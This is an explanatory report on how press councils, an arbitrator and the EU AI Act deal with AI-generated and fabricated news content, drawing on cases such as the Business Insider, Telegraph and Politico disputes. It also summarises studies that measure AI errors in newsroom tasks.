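
The breach of clause 3 suggests that deleting an article does not count as correcting it. The council had taken the same view in December 2025, when it reprimanded Stern.de for removing a story with invented details without openly admitting the error. This seems right, because a reader who never went back to the essay still believes the lonely mother is real.

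The council did not explain how the essay got onto the site. An editor may have invented the mother, or a contributor may have deceived the newsroom, as "Margaux Blanchard" apparently deceived Business Insider. The code holds the publication responsible either way. The difference matters more to other newsrooms, because checking contributors' identities won't stop an editor from making up a contributor.

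### Why the German code has no labelling rule

The council had prepared for such a case in September 2024, when its plenary meeting added two sentences to the code's preamble. The sentences, quoted in Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024), make anyone who commits to the code ethically responsible for all editorial content, however they produced it, including artificially generated content. The council presented the addition as confirming what the code already meant. In practice, the addition rules out the excuse that a machine made the mistake.

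The plenary saw no need to make newsrooms label AI-generated text. Manfred Protze, then the council's spokesman, argued that it makes no difference to a complaint who produced an article or which tools they used, because the newsroom owes the same duty of care in every case. However, newsrooms must label AI-generated pictures as symbolic illustrations so that nobody takes them for a record of real events. An older guideline on illustrations already required this, and the council had applied it to AI images before the amendment.

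Treating the two differently makes sense because a realistic picture implies that a camera was there, whereas a sentence about a council vote is true or false whoever wrote it. The Business Insider essay falls in between, because a first-person account also implies that somebody was there. But the existing clause on truthfulness was enough to deal with it, which supports the council's view that it did not need a new rule.

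The argument for labels is stronger when the text is accurate, because readers then have no false statement to complain about. Without a label, they can't tell that a columnist they pay to read relied on a model for the reasoning. A label might also prompt readers to check the facts more carefully. The European Union has legislated separately on labelling, so the council's position does not settle what German publishers must do.

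The Press Council of South Africa was more prescriptive in guidance it issued in January 2024, which ranks below the country's press code. TechCentral, a technology site and council member, reported that the guidance makes publications responsible for whatever their tools produce. The council also tells them to have people check any AI-generated material and to indicate clearly which items they used AI to generate. A rule that a person must check everything is easy to satisfy on paper, as CNET's audit showed. The German approach avoids this problem by judging the published article, but it gives editors less guidance on what to do before publication.

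### Casdorff, Voigt and Döpfner

In June 2026 German newspapers argued about opinion pieces that real people had used AI to write. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (*FAZ*) had published a guest article by Mario Voigt, the premier of the state of Thuringia, and removed it from its website after learning that he had used AI to create it. A few days later it emerged that Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former publisher and editor-in-chief of the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, had used AI to compose columns. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) quotes his apology for a "huge mistake". The *Tagesspiegel* stopped publishing his columns and took several offline while it examined them.

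Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Business Insider's owner, Axel Springer, thought the *FAZ* was wrong to delete Voigt's article. He prompted an AI to write a polemic against the newspaper and published it under his own name. The column accused the *FAZ* of acting like a "stagecoach-lobby" trying to ban the car.

The Press Council's position partly supports Döpfner, since it does not regard the choice of tool as an ethical question. The *Tagesspiegel* was enforcing its own guidelines, which are stricter than the code and require authors to do the judging, weighing and writing themselves. DW mentions no factual errors in any of the three authors' work, so a complaint to the council would probably have to rest on truthfulness, arguing that a byline implies to readers that the named person wrote the piece.

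The Business Insider reprimand does not show whether that argument would succeed, because the essay's author and her experiences did not exist, while Casdorff is a real commentator who may well have held every opinion in his columns. Of the three, Döpfner's column is the easiest to defend, because he has said how he made it and nobody doubts that he disagrees with the *FAZ*, and Casdorff's columns are the hardest. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that readers buy newspapers for particular authors' expertise and perspective, and could see undisclosed AI opinion pieces as deception.

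She also said that editors can't rely solely on what authors tell them. The *FAZ* could have asked Voigt about AI before publication, but a politician's office might not have known or might not have answered honestly.

### Invented stories that may not involve AI

The German council issued 51 reprimands at its meetings in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. It described only one, the Business Insider case, as involving AI, although the material in several other cases looks at first sight like a model's work.

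Deutscher Presserat's *Mehrere Rügen für Nahost-Berichterstattung* (2025) describes a Bild.de article about a casino robbery in Switzerland. The article contained invented details: statements from a nonexistent security employee, a hotel room for watching the gaming table, a rigged card-dealing device and a croupier working for the gang. Bild.de cited a Swiss news site that had reported none of this. Stern.de then copied the story, including the invented details, and also named the Swiss site as its source. Either a model or a person could have produced these details. The council wrote that the newsroom had made them up and did not mention AI.

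Another reprimand, in Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026), concerned a story on the *Berliner Zeitung*'s website about Ukraine rejecting a Russian Christmas ceasefire. Russia had made no such offer in 2025. The committee found clear signs that the article reused a report from 2023, including an almost identical quotation from a Russian army spokesman. Somebody had cut the words that dated the ceasefire to 6 January, which made the quotation look current. A model told to update an old article might do this, as might a dishonest or careless editor. The committee could establish the breach by comparing the two published articles, without knowing how the change was made.

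This is a strength of judging the text rather than the tool, but it also makes rulings a poor way to count AI errors. The councils see only what somebody complains about, and complainants rarely know how an article was produced. The Schweizer Presserat, the Swiss press council, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it had never received a complaint about improper use of AI. It still decided that autumn to revise its AI guide, which was less than two years old, because the technology was changing so quickly. The Austrian council handled 503 cases in 2025. Its *Tätigkeitsbericht des Österreichischen Presserats für das Jahr 2025* summarises a selection of them, which includes none about AI. A model could have produced some of the false statements in these councils' files without anyone noticing.

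### Fraser v Telegraph

In Britain, readers suspected the use of AI in a case where it probably wasn't used. On 25 May 2025 the *Telegraph* published an online article about a named couple who earned £345,000 and could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. The freelance journalist Ian Fraser could find no trace of them online. The family photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014, and he found it implausible that such a family would object to their gardener raising his price from £230 to £245 a year.

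The newspaper removed the article after seven hours. On 18 June it apologised, admitted that it could not verify the details, and denied that anyone had used AI to create the story. Tobitt's *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* supports the denial. It reports that a real journalist wrote the article from a phone interview arranged by a PR working for a financial planning firm. The man on the phone had apparently given a false name. The gardener's odd price rise, one of the details that made Fraser suspicious, was a subeditor's mistake.

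IPSO asked the *Telegraph* how the article had come to be published. The newspaper had interviewed nine people for an internal investigation, but it said the findings were confidential and declined to explain. IPSO upheld the complaint anyway. Its reasoning, set out in IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), went roughly as follows:

1. Publications are expected to demonstrate what they did to avoid publishing inaccurate information.
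2. The *Telegraph* offered no evidence of adequate checks before publication, and within hours it could no longer stand by the story. This was a serious failure to take care.
3. No source corroborated the family's existence or circumstances, so IPSO had enough grounds to find the article significantly inaccurate.
4. The newspaper could not say which remaining details were wrong, so no correction could put the record straight.

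IPSO ordered the *Telegraph* to publish the ruling as a separate article, with a link in the top half of its homepage for 24 hours.

The first step matters most for AI because a publisher that can't show how it checked a story can lose the case even if nobody establishes where the false material came from. Fraser did not need an AI detector, and under this reasoning, a newspaper that did use a model would gain nothing by denying it. The German council drew a similar conclusion from missing evidence in June 2026, when it reprimanded Bild.de and the *B.Z.* website over a false story that Afghan evacuees had missed a flight because they were shopping. Both said they had relied on official information but did not produce it when asked, and the committee took this into account in finding a serious breach of due care.

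The disadvantage is that IPSO never officially established what went wrong. Other editors know about the PR and the false name because Tobitt reported them. The refusal does not seem to have harmed the *Telegraph* much. The paper had already admitted that it had not taken due care, and when IPSO decided how prominently the ruling should appear, it gave the paper credit for quickly removing the article and apologising.

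The *Telegraph* and Business Insider cases probably had different causes, but somebody should have caught both by confirming that the person in the story existed.

### Blaming somebody else

Publishers often argue that someone outside the newsroom is responsible for an error, and press councils had dealt with this argument long before AI. In a recent case, the Austrian newspaper *Kurier* published what looked like a new interview with Clint Eastwood, with eight questions and answers. A freelancer had assembled it from Eastwood's remarks in earlier interviews. The newspaper's lawyer argued that the paper was not at fault because it could not have expected this from an experienced journalist.

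The Austrian council did not examine whether editors could have spotted the problem. It held that the freelancer's fault counted as the newspaper's, since otherwise a publication could always blame the writer. It added that a publication must answer for journalistic errors even in a guest commentary. By that standard, the *FAZ* would have had to answer for any false figure Voigt took from his model. The same would apply to a newspaper that printed something like the *Chicago Sun-Times*' reading list.

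The German council applied the principle to another department's work in March 2026. The magazine *TV Digital* had printed health pages that promoted individual products. Its editors said the pages belonged to a different title from the same publisher, but the committee held them responsible for what appeared in their magazine.

Swiss practice exempts newsrooms from checking reports by professional news agencies. The website tio.ch published an agency item containing a grave allegation by Hamas against Israel, without checking or questioning it. The Swiss council said the site should have been more alert but, because of this exemption, did not reprimand it. The council also did not rule on the agency, which was not a party to the complaint and had had no chance to defend itself. The exemption is reasonable, since a small site can't repeat an agency's reporting, but it depends on the agency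 having done the checking. If an agency starts sending out model-written copy, a Swiss reader who finds an error may have to complain about the agency rather than the site where the error appeared.

### Politico's "outside the newsroom" defence

Politico, the American political news organisation that Axel Springer also owns, made a version of this argument about software. It had introduced two AI products. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report Builder let Politico Pro subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's archive.

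According to Talking Biz News, the union for Politico's journalists, the PEN Guild, alleged that one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union said that Politico then quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual correction procedure. In *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, Ponsford (2025) reports that, by the union's account, the arbitrator found that the summaries had appeared in prime positions on the homepage, without human editing and outside the normal content system. MediaPost's *AI Fail* instead describes the summary tool as under editorial control but updating so fast that editors could barely keep up. In both accounts, readers could see errors before an editor had dealt with them.

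Report Builder also produced false statements. At a hearing on 11 July 2025, Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, argued that Report Builder's reports could not be held to the usual editorial standard because the tool was "outside the newsroom". MediaPost, drawing on a transcript that Nieman Lab obtained, quotes him as saying he would not publish a report as an article "because it's not an article".

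Accepting Schatz's defence would let a publisher lower its standards for any text by having another department launch it. These reports carried Politico's brand and drew on its journalists' work, and subscribers were presumably paying for Politico's reliability. Schatz did have a point about the practicalities, because subscribers can request a report at any hour on any subject and no editor could read them all first. People also expect less of a search result than of an article.

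The arbitrator ruled in the union's favour in November 2025. He found that Politico had broken its collective agreement by launching both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The agreement required 60 days' notice, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom* quotes the arbitrator's decision, which calls AI "the clear winner" if the goal is speed and accuracy and accountability are sacrificed. He contrasted this with treating both as the baseline.

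Most published accounts of the decision come from the union side, which emphasises its victory. The ruling also interprets one contract, so it does not set an editorial standard for other newsrooms. But it did have consequences at Politico, which agreed after months of negotiation to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as NewsGuild had announced by May 2026. This was a considerable retreat for a company whose chief executive, Döpfner, had told staff that they needed to explain themselves only if they *didn't* use AI.

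### What each body can compel

The table compares what the German council, IPSO and the arbitrator achieved in these cases.

| | German Press Council | IPSO | Politico's arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Treats a missing correction as a further breach | Found the *Telegraph*'s apology insufficient | None reported |
| Publication of the ruling | Expected, but some outlets don't comply | Ordered, with its position on the homepage | The union publicised it |
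| Account of what happened | Not given for Business Insider | Requested, but the *Telegraph* refused | A senior editor answered questions at a hearing |
| Effect on the AI tool | None reported | Not applicable | Politico withdrew both tools after negotiations |

The arbitration achieved more than the press council rulings because Politico had signed a contract that covered AI tools. Union members had negotiated the AI clauses before the dispute, as part of their first agreement with the company. A reader misled by Report Builder could not have used those clauses. Any reader can complain to a press council, but the councils depend on publishers' cooperation.

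That cooperation has been fragile in Germany. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *70 Jahre Presserat* (2026) reports that the council stopped work from 1982 to 1985 because nobody had settled whether newspapers had to print its reprimands. Its managing director, Roman Portack, now says outlets publish more than 80 per cent of them. He says in Grimberg's *70 Jahre Selbstkontrolle* (2026) that the outlets that fail to publish are mostly small ones with little experience of the council. Even a published reprimand may reach few people. Mey's *„Digitale Leichen“* (2026) argues that hardly anyone learns of reprimands for online articles because of the council's own rules.

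Some publications are outside a press council's jurisdiction. The German council covers podcasts, videos and social media posts as well as articles, but only if the newsroom behind them has committed to its code, as its current spokesman explains in *Presserat-Sprecher Döbler*. A site that fills its pages with generated text has little reason to do so. In Austria, krone.at has not accepted the council's arbitration, so people it writes about can't bring a formal complaint there, but the council can still publish an opinion if a reader alerts it. Two of the outlets that the Swiss council ruled against in 2025 did not publish even a summary of the decision, one of them despite two reminders.

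None of the published accounts mentions anyone examining a model. An examination would have added little in the Business Insider case, because the fault lay in presenting an AI as a mother. It could have been very useful with Report Builder, because a complaint about one report shows only that the tool failed once, whereas someone with access could run a few hundred typical requests and count the errors. They would need to act quickly, because the newsroom may have replaced the model by the time a case ends. IPSO took nearly nine months to conclude Fraser's complaint, and the Swiss council's cases now take a year and a half on average.

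Process records are easier to keep and more useful in most cases. For an AI-assisted story, they would include the prompt, the source material, the model's output, and the name of whoever checked each quotation and where they checked it. Newsrooms already have a motive to keep these records, because IPSO may find that a publisher made no checks if it can't show them. But IPSO's reasoning gives newsrooms little reason to hand over records that make them look bad.

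The Swiss council has made it harder to complain. To reduce its backlog, it now charges private individuals 100 francs for a first complaint, which used to be free, and has cut the deadline from three months to 20 days for anyone not directly affected by the article. If a newspaper quotes an expert who doesn't exist, only readers can object, and they have 20 days to notice the fabrication and file a complaint.

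## The European labelling rule and its exemption for edited text

The German Press Council saw no need for newsrooms to label AI-generated text, but European Union law sometimes requires German publishers to do so. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has obliged publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers will probably rely on this exemption, so the rule's effect depends largely on what counts as review.

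### What the law requires

The duty falls on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally. A deployer that uses AI to generate or manipulate a text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the duty disappears only if both of these conditions hold:

- The text has undergone human review or editorial control.
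- A person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, as including politics, health, consumer safety and any cultural development that people might debate. They exclude a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. This rule would therefore probably not have covered Politico's Report Builder, which wrote reports for individual subscribers, though another part of Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

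The deployer is normally the publishing company, not the journalist, so the legal duty falls on whoever chose the tool. But a company that only passes on other people's AI-generated content, with no authority over how they used AI, is not a deployer. A European newspaper that unknowingly printed something like the *Chicago Sun-Times*' reading list might have no duty to label it, though it could still face a press council.

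The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the labelling duty unchanged. In Article 50, it rewrote only the paragraph on codes of practice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the only delay applied to a different duty, which requires AI developers to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. Developers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, but publishers got no extra time.

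Readers must be able to see the label without clicking on anything or searching the terms of use. CNET's old disclosure, which appeared only when readers hovered over the byline, would probably fail this test.

### Three versions of the library story

Suppose three newspapers in the EU cover the council's vote to close the library.

In the first case, a reporter writes the story, an AI tool corrects her spelling, and an editor checks the facts and publishes it. This story needs no label, because the editor's check would exempt it even if correcting the spelling counted as manipulating the text. Labrador CMS, a publishing-software company, also lists spell-checking among the uses that don't need a label. Article 50's exception for "standard editing" applies to the developers' duty to mark output, and Article 50(4) has no such exception.

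Under the Commission's guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Correcting a spelling mistake at that point would be harmless, but a tool that shortened the story to fit the page might cut the council's reason for closing the library.

At the second newspaper, a model drafts the story from a transcript. The editor reads the draft for two minutes, finds it plausible and publishes it with the wrong vote count of 7–2. The story needs a label because "cursory editorial approval" does not count as review under the guidelines, and neither do grammar checks or automated review. If the draft had been correct, an editor who skimmed it would have published the same words as one who checked it against the recording, but only the first would have had to label them. A reader therefore can't tell from the article whether a label is missing.

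The third newspaper publishes a story that a reporter wrote and an editor checked. Its software then has a model write a three-sentence summary and automatically posts it on the homepage. The summary needs a label, and the Commission's list of examples includes an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The editor's check of the article doesn't count as a review of the summary, because the model wrote the summary afterwards. The same would apply to versions rewritten for different audiences, like those Yu and colleagues tested, if nobody reviewed them before publication. An editor could check one summary against its article in about a minute and avoid the label, but she couldn't do this for hundreds a day.

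### Whether review means verification

Article 50(4) does not mention fact-checking, but the guidelines describe it as "a minimum requirement" and define human review as a deliberate examination of the content by somebody who knows the subject. This standard is close to verification, and stricter than many newsrooms' promises that a person will look at AI output.

However, a publisher can rely on editorial control instead. The guidelines define this as control that an editor exercises in practice, with the authority to approve, change or reject a text on grounds that include its accuracy. This might require the editor to check every article, or only to be able to stop one. The guidelines do not accept cursory approval, which suggests the stricter reading. But the Commission also allows media companies to rely on their existing procedures, which may not include comparing every claim with its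 source. Its shorter question-and-answer page mentions fact-checking only in connection with editorial control.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Until it does, a publisher that wants to safely omit labels should have someone verify the claims in each AI-drafted article. The guidelines don't specify how many facts this person must check, so a newspaper that verified the result of a council vote but not the councillors' ages would still be taking some risk.

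### Who could find out

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, supervise most publishers under this law. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. No press council has comparable powers, but an authority still needs evidence that the review did not happen.

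Publishers don't have to create much of that evidence. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the accompanying code as voluntary. News organisations that sign it and already follow editorial standards can use their existing procedures to qualify for the exemption. Other signatories must name the person or company with editorial responsibility and describe their review staff and procedures, but they don't have to document the review of individual texts. Publishers that don't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions.

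In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to a first draft of the code that would have required procedures and documentation for human review. They warned that this would be hard to put into practice and would raise constitutional problems. Their concern is reasonable, because notes on how a reporter verified a story can identify a confidential source, and a government authority should not read them routinely. But without such notes, an authority investigating the 7–2 story would have little evidence except the editor's word.

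A newsroom could keep the record in-house and show it to a press council if somebody complained. Editing software may also hold useful evidence. If its log shows that the editor approved the draft 40 seconds after receiving it, she can't have checked it against a three-hour recording. A gap of an hour would prove much less, since she might have been doing something else.

### AI use in American newspapers

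Evidence from the United States suggests that few newspapers disclose AI use voluntarily. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025 and ran them through the commercial detector Pangram. It flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, classing 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones.

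The researchers then looked for disclosures in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found them in only seven. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Twelve of the other 14 allowed AI and two prohibited it.

They also checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or wrong statistic, in 41 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. Part of the gap may exist because small papers use AI more and probably have fewer editors. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the AI-generated articles had not received the fact-checking expected under the European guidelines.

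All these results depend on the detector, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. They tested it on opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five of 5,029. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the study's news articles, compared with the roughly 17,000 it flagged in total. So false positives probably don't explain the main result. But the opinion articles came from three national newspapers, and the detector may make more mistakes on local news.

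A second detector, GPTZero, agreed less often. Of 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, it judged 108 to be human-written. Russell and colleagues think this is mostly because the two products treat mixed texts differently. If Pangram was wrong about all the disputed articles, and the same proportion held across the study, the share of AI-generated articles would fall from 5.2 to about 4.1 per cent.

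A detector can't determine what an editor did, which is the bigger problem for enforcing a labelling rule. Some of the 193 articles without a disclosure might have qualified for the European exemption because somebody had checked them carefully. An authority could use a detector to choose which publishers to question, but it would need other evidence to establish a violation.

### How readers respond to a notice

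*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amsterdam study that used eye tracking to compare short and detailed notices. Each participant read 12 short articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely generated from real news stories. The first four had no notice. For the remaining eight, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

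Readers with the one-line notice spent about 19 per cent longer looking at the text than those with the detailed one, even though the detailed notice took longer to read. They also made more eye movements, averaging 222 per article compared with 187. Compared with no notice, the one-line version clearly increased reading time only for lifestyle articles. Pupil size and readers' own ratings of mental effort barely changed.

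Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice alerts readers to AI without explaining its role, so they search the article for clues. Alternatively, the detailed notice may have made readers less suspicious by assuring them that a journalist or editor had reviewed the article. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it did not test whether the readers who looked longer noticed more errors. It was also small, with usable eye-tracking data from 30 people recruited on a research campus, most of whom knew a lot about AI.

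The distinction matters in Europe because the law requires a label only on text that has not had proper review, so a publisher can't honestly add the reassuring sentence about human editors to that label. The official EU icon, which marks a text with "AI" and "generated" or "modified", is much closer to the one-line notice.

Many readers will miss any notice. Six of the 40 recruits had not noticed or read theirs in at least one session, although the instructions told them to read it first. Of the remaining 34, 22 preferred the detailed notice, but six participants said it was too long and that people would skip it like a cookie banner. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could expand.

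### Labels and the duty to be accurate

People who favour labels argue that readers are entitled to know how a newspaper produced its articles, and readers seem to agree. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 76 per cent of Americans considered it important to know whether AI had generated the text they were reading. A label lets readers who distrust AI avoid the article or look for another source before acting on it.

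The European rule may also encourage verification. Prajod and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people trusted news less when it carried an AI label. If publishers expect this reaction, they have a reason to check an article properly so that they can publish it without the label. The incentive would be stronger if authorities could tell when a publisher had only claimed to check.

The argument against labels is that they shift attention from whether an article is true to how it was written. In one of the experiments, labels made people rate both true and false headlines as less accurate. A reader who discounts everything with a label is no better at spotting the wrong vote count, and may reject an accurate report of the library's closure. Labels also give publishers a way to avoid checking. Under Article 50(4), the third newspaper can keep posting unreviewed summaries as long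 as it labels them.

This objection is a good reason not to treat a label as a defence, but it only weakly supports abolishing labels. The AI Act does not cancel a publisher's other duties. If a summary wrongly reports the vote as 7–2, the newspaper should correct the error and answer for it, even if the text is labelled as AI-generated.

### What a label can do for an editor

A label for readers appears when the article is published, which is too late to help an editor catch an error. A label inside the newsroom could help much more. If the *Times*' editors had seen a note beside the Poilievre quotation saying it came from an AI search, they would have known to compare it with the speech. Such a note would have to stay with the passage from the reporter's notes to the final draft, because a general statement that the reporter used AI would not show which lines to check.

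The machine-readable marks that developers must now add won't reliably identify short passages of generated text. The code of practice treats texts shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that models process, as too short to watermark reliably with current methods. That is very roughly 150 words, and an invented quotation is usually much shorter. A reporter would therefore have to mark the passage by hand, and might forget.

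The most useful part of the detailed notice in the Amsterdam experiment, once an article was published, may have been the address for reporting errors. If the reader who questioned the Poilievre quotation had been given such an address, and someone at the *Times* had checked it daily, the correction might have come much sooner. It would be just as useful to include an address on articles that need no label.

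## Measured errors in newsroom tasks, and who caught them

CNET's audit counted errors that had reached readers. An editor deciding how to check AI-assisted work also needs to know how many errors a model makes before publication and who catches them. Few researchers have measured both. The closest study followed a student newsroom that used a model to turn local news stories into short TikTok videos.

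### Twenty-six videos and one editor

Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, put together a team of five journalism students, with a faculty member as editor and two research assistants doing market research. Each student aimed to make one video a week for 14 weeks. In these "news reels", the student usually played two characters explaining a story to each other, such as a school district and a teachers' union discussing a teacher shortage.

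The students could use ReelFramer, a tool built on the language model GPT-4, which worked in stages:

1. The student entered a news article, and the tool extracted its people, places and activities.
2. The student chose a format: an explanatory dialogue, a re-enactment or a comic analogy.
3. The tool suggested characters, a plot, a setting and the key facts. The student could accept, edit or regenerate them.
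4. The tool wrote a script, which the student could change in the same ways.

The students said they rewrote about half of each script. They then filmed it and brought the video to a weekly meeting, where the editor asked for changes or approved it. By that point a student had read, edited and spoken every line.

The editor graded the first version of each video. An issue was major if the student had to reshoot the whole video, and minor if reshooting part of it was enough. After talking to the student, she decided where the issue had come from. If the tool had drafted a faulty line and the student had not fixed it, she attributed the issue to the tool.

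The tool introduced 11 of the 15 major issues and 15 of the 19 minor ones, and the students had accepted all 26 of those issues. Only three of the 26 first versions needed no changes, and 12 needed a complete reshoot.

Only a minority of these issues were false facts. The most common major issue was an overly positive tone, which made a report on a small town's award for its charm sound like an advertisement. Other scripts were too long or had too few facts. The minor issues included confusing character names and odd phrases such as "a little bird told me", which also hides the source in a news report. The students typically answered "I guess it seemed OK" when the editor asked why they had kept such phrases.

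Two professional television journalists then used the tool for four weeks and made three videos each. The tool introduced four of their six major issues and five of their eight minor ones. In one script, a character proposed to "start training my own railings". The journalist had filmed the line without knowing what it meant, and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

### What the second reader added

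The students caught the tool's worst suggestions themselves. For a story about doulas, who support women through pregnancy and birth, the tool proposed that the students play pregnant Black women. They wrote parts for worried relatives instead. They abandoned a video about a women's basketball club and Black History Month because none of them could respectfully play the roles. They were much less likely to notice lines that were merely empty or strange.

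Wang and colleagues think the journalists treated the tool as an expert because making such videos was new to them. This fits the professionals' results. Both improved quickly after the editor pointed out the problems, and neither had to change their third video. The students improved less evenly, and one had to completely reshoot the third, fourth and fifth videos.

It probably helped that the editor had not spent hours working on the script. A second reader also seems to help most when they know something the first reader doesn't. The editor realised, as the creators had not, that many younger viewers would not know the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation that one professional's video used as a character to explain a scam. In Norway, an economics journalist had similarly spotted the loaded phrase in TV2's quiz.

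The study can't show that the tool made the videos worse. The tool accounted for 76 per cent of the issues, but students used it for 77 per cent of the videos. The six videos made without it are too few for a fair comparison, and students sometimes skipped the tool because they already knew the story well. One student made three videos without it, and all three lacked enough information to publish. A proper control would have given the same articles to students with and without the tool. The researchers showed viewers one student video made without the tool, but they asked how informative and appealing it was and did not count its errors.

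The same editor also found, graded and attributed all the issues, and nobody checked what she had missed. Her 34 findings therefore don't show what share of the problems she caught. Few of the findings concerned false facts, so they are weak evidence of whether she would have noticed a wrong vote count.

### Correct facts in an unsupported claim

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested a task closer to investigative reporting. They collected 300 documents about the American attempt to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked three AI tools five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents available, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers checked all 40 answers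 sentence by sentence.

Twelve answers, or 30 per cent, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13 per cent (two of 15 answers) for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the passages it uses. If the three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would produce two or fewer of the 12 bad answers by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so its advantage is likely but not certain. The tools date from summer 2025, and current versions may have quite different error rates.

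Several hallucinations contained made-up quotations, but most did not involve invented names or numbers. More often the tools showed what the researchers call interpretive overconfidence, describing documents in ways the text did not support, such as calling a filing "intended for legal practitioners". They also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers was stated as fact. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that appeared nowhere in the document it cited.

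Such errors are harder to spot than a false name or date. Suppose a councillor claims at the library meeting that closing the building would save £80,000 a year, and the model's draft reads: "Closing the library will save £80,000 a year." An editor who searches the transcript for the figure will find it and may move on. Looking up a vote count settles whether it is right, but the error here is the omission of "the councillor said". To notice that, the editor has to check who was speaking and whether anyone disagreed. The sentence doesn't look odd, because news stories often state established facts without naming a source.

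Without the attribution, a councillor's claim becomes the newspaper's own, and the newspaper has to answer for it if the saving turns out to be £20,000.

An unsupported description of a document takes even longer to check, because there is no passage to compare it with. The editor may have to read the whole document to be sure that nothing supports it. Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the subject, and who made each claim. They also say that facts and names in the answers are likely to be accurate, but assuming this of quotations is risky because the tools made some up in this test.

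### 45 per cent wrong or 83 per cent right

Two larger studies seem to disagree about how reliable AI is with news. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found a significant issue in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers. The EBU was still citing that figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Yet *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found that articles fully supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in an average browser summary.

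For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had each answered 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists rated an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

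Sourcing problems accounted for much of the 45 per cent. In 31 per cent of answers, the assistant gave no source, misdescribed one or cited a page that did not support the claim. Twenty per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants, but the rate of significant accuracy problems was between 18 and 22 per cent for all four.

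Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that included one, 12 per cent had significant errors in the wording or attribution. Perplexity quoted a union leader complaining of "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she said "savage pay cuts".

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. The share of the BBC's own answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. Newer models have probably improved further.

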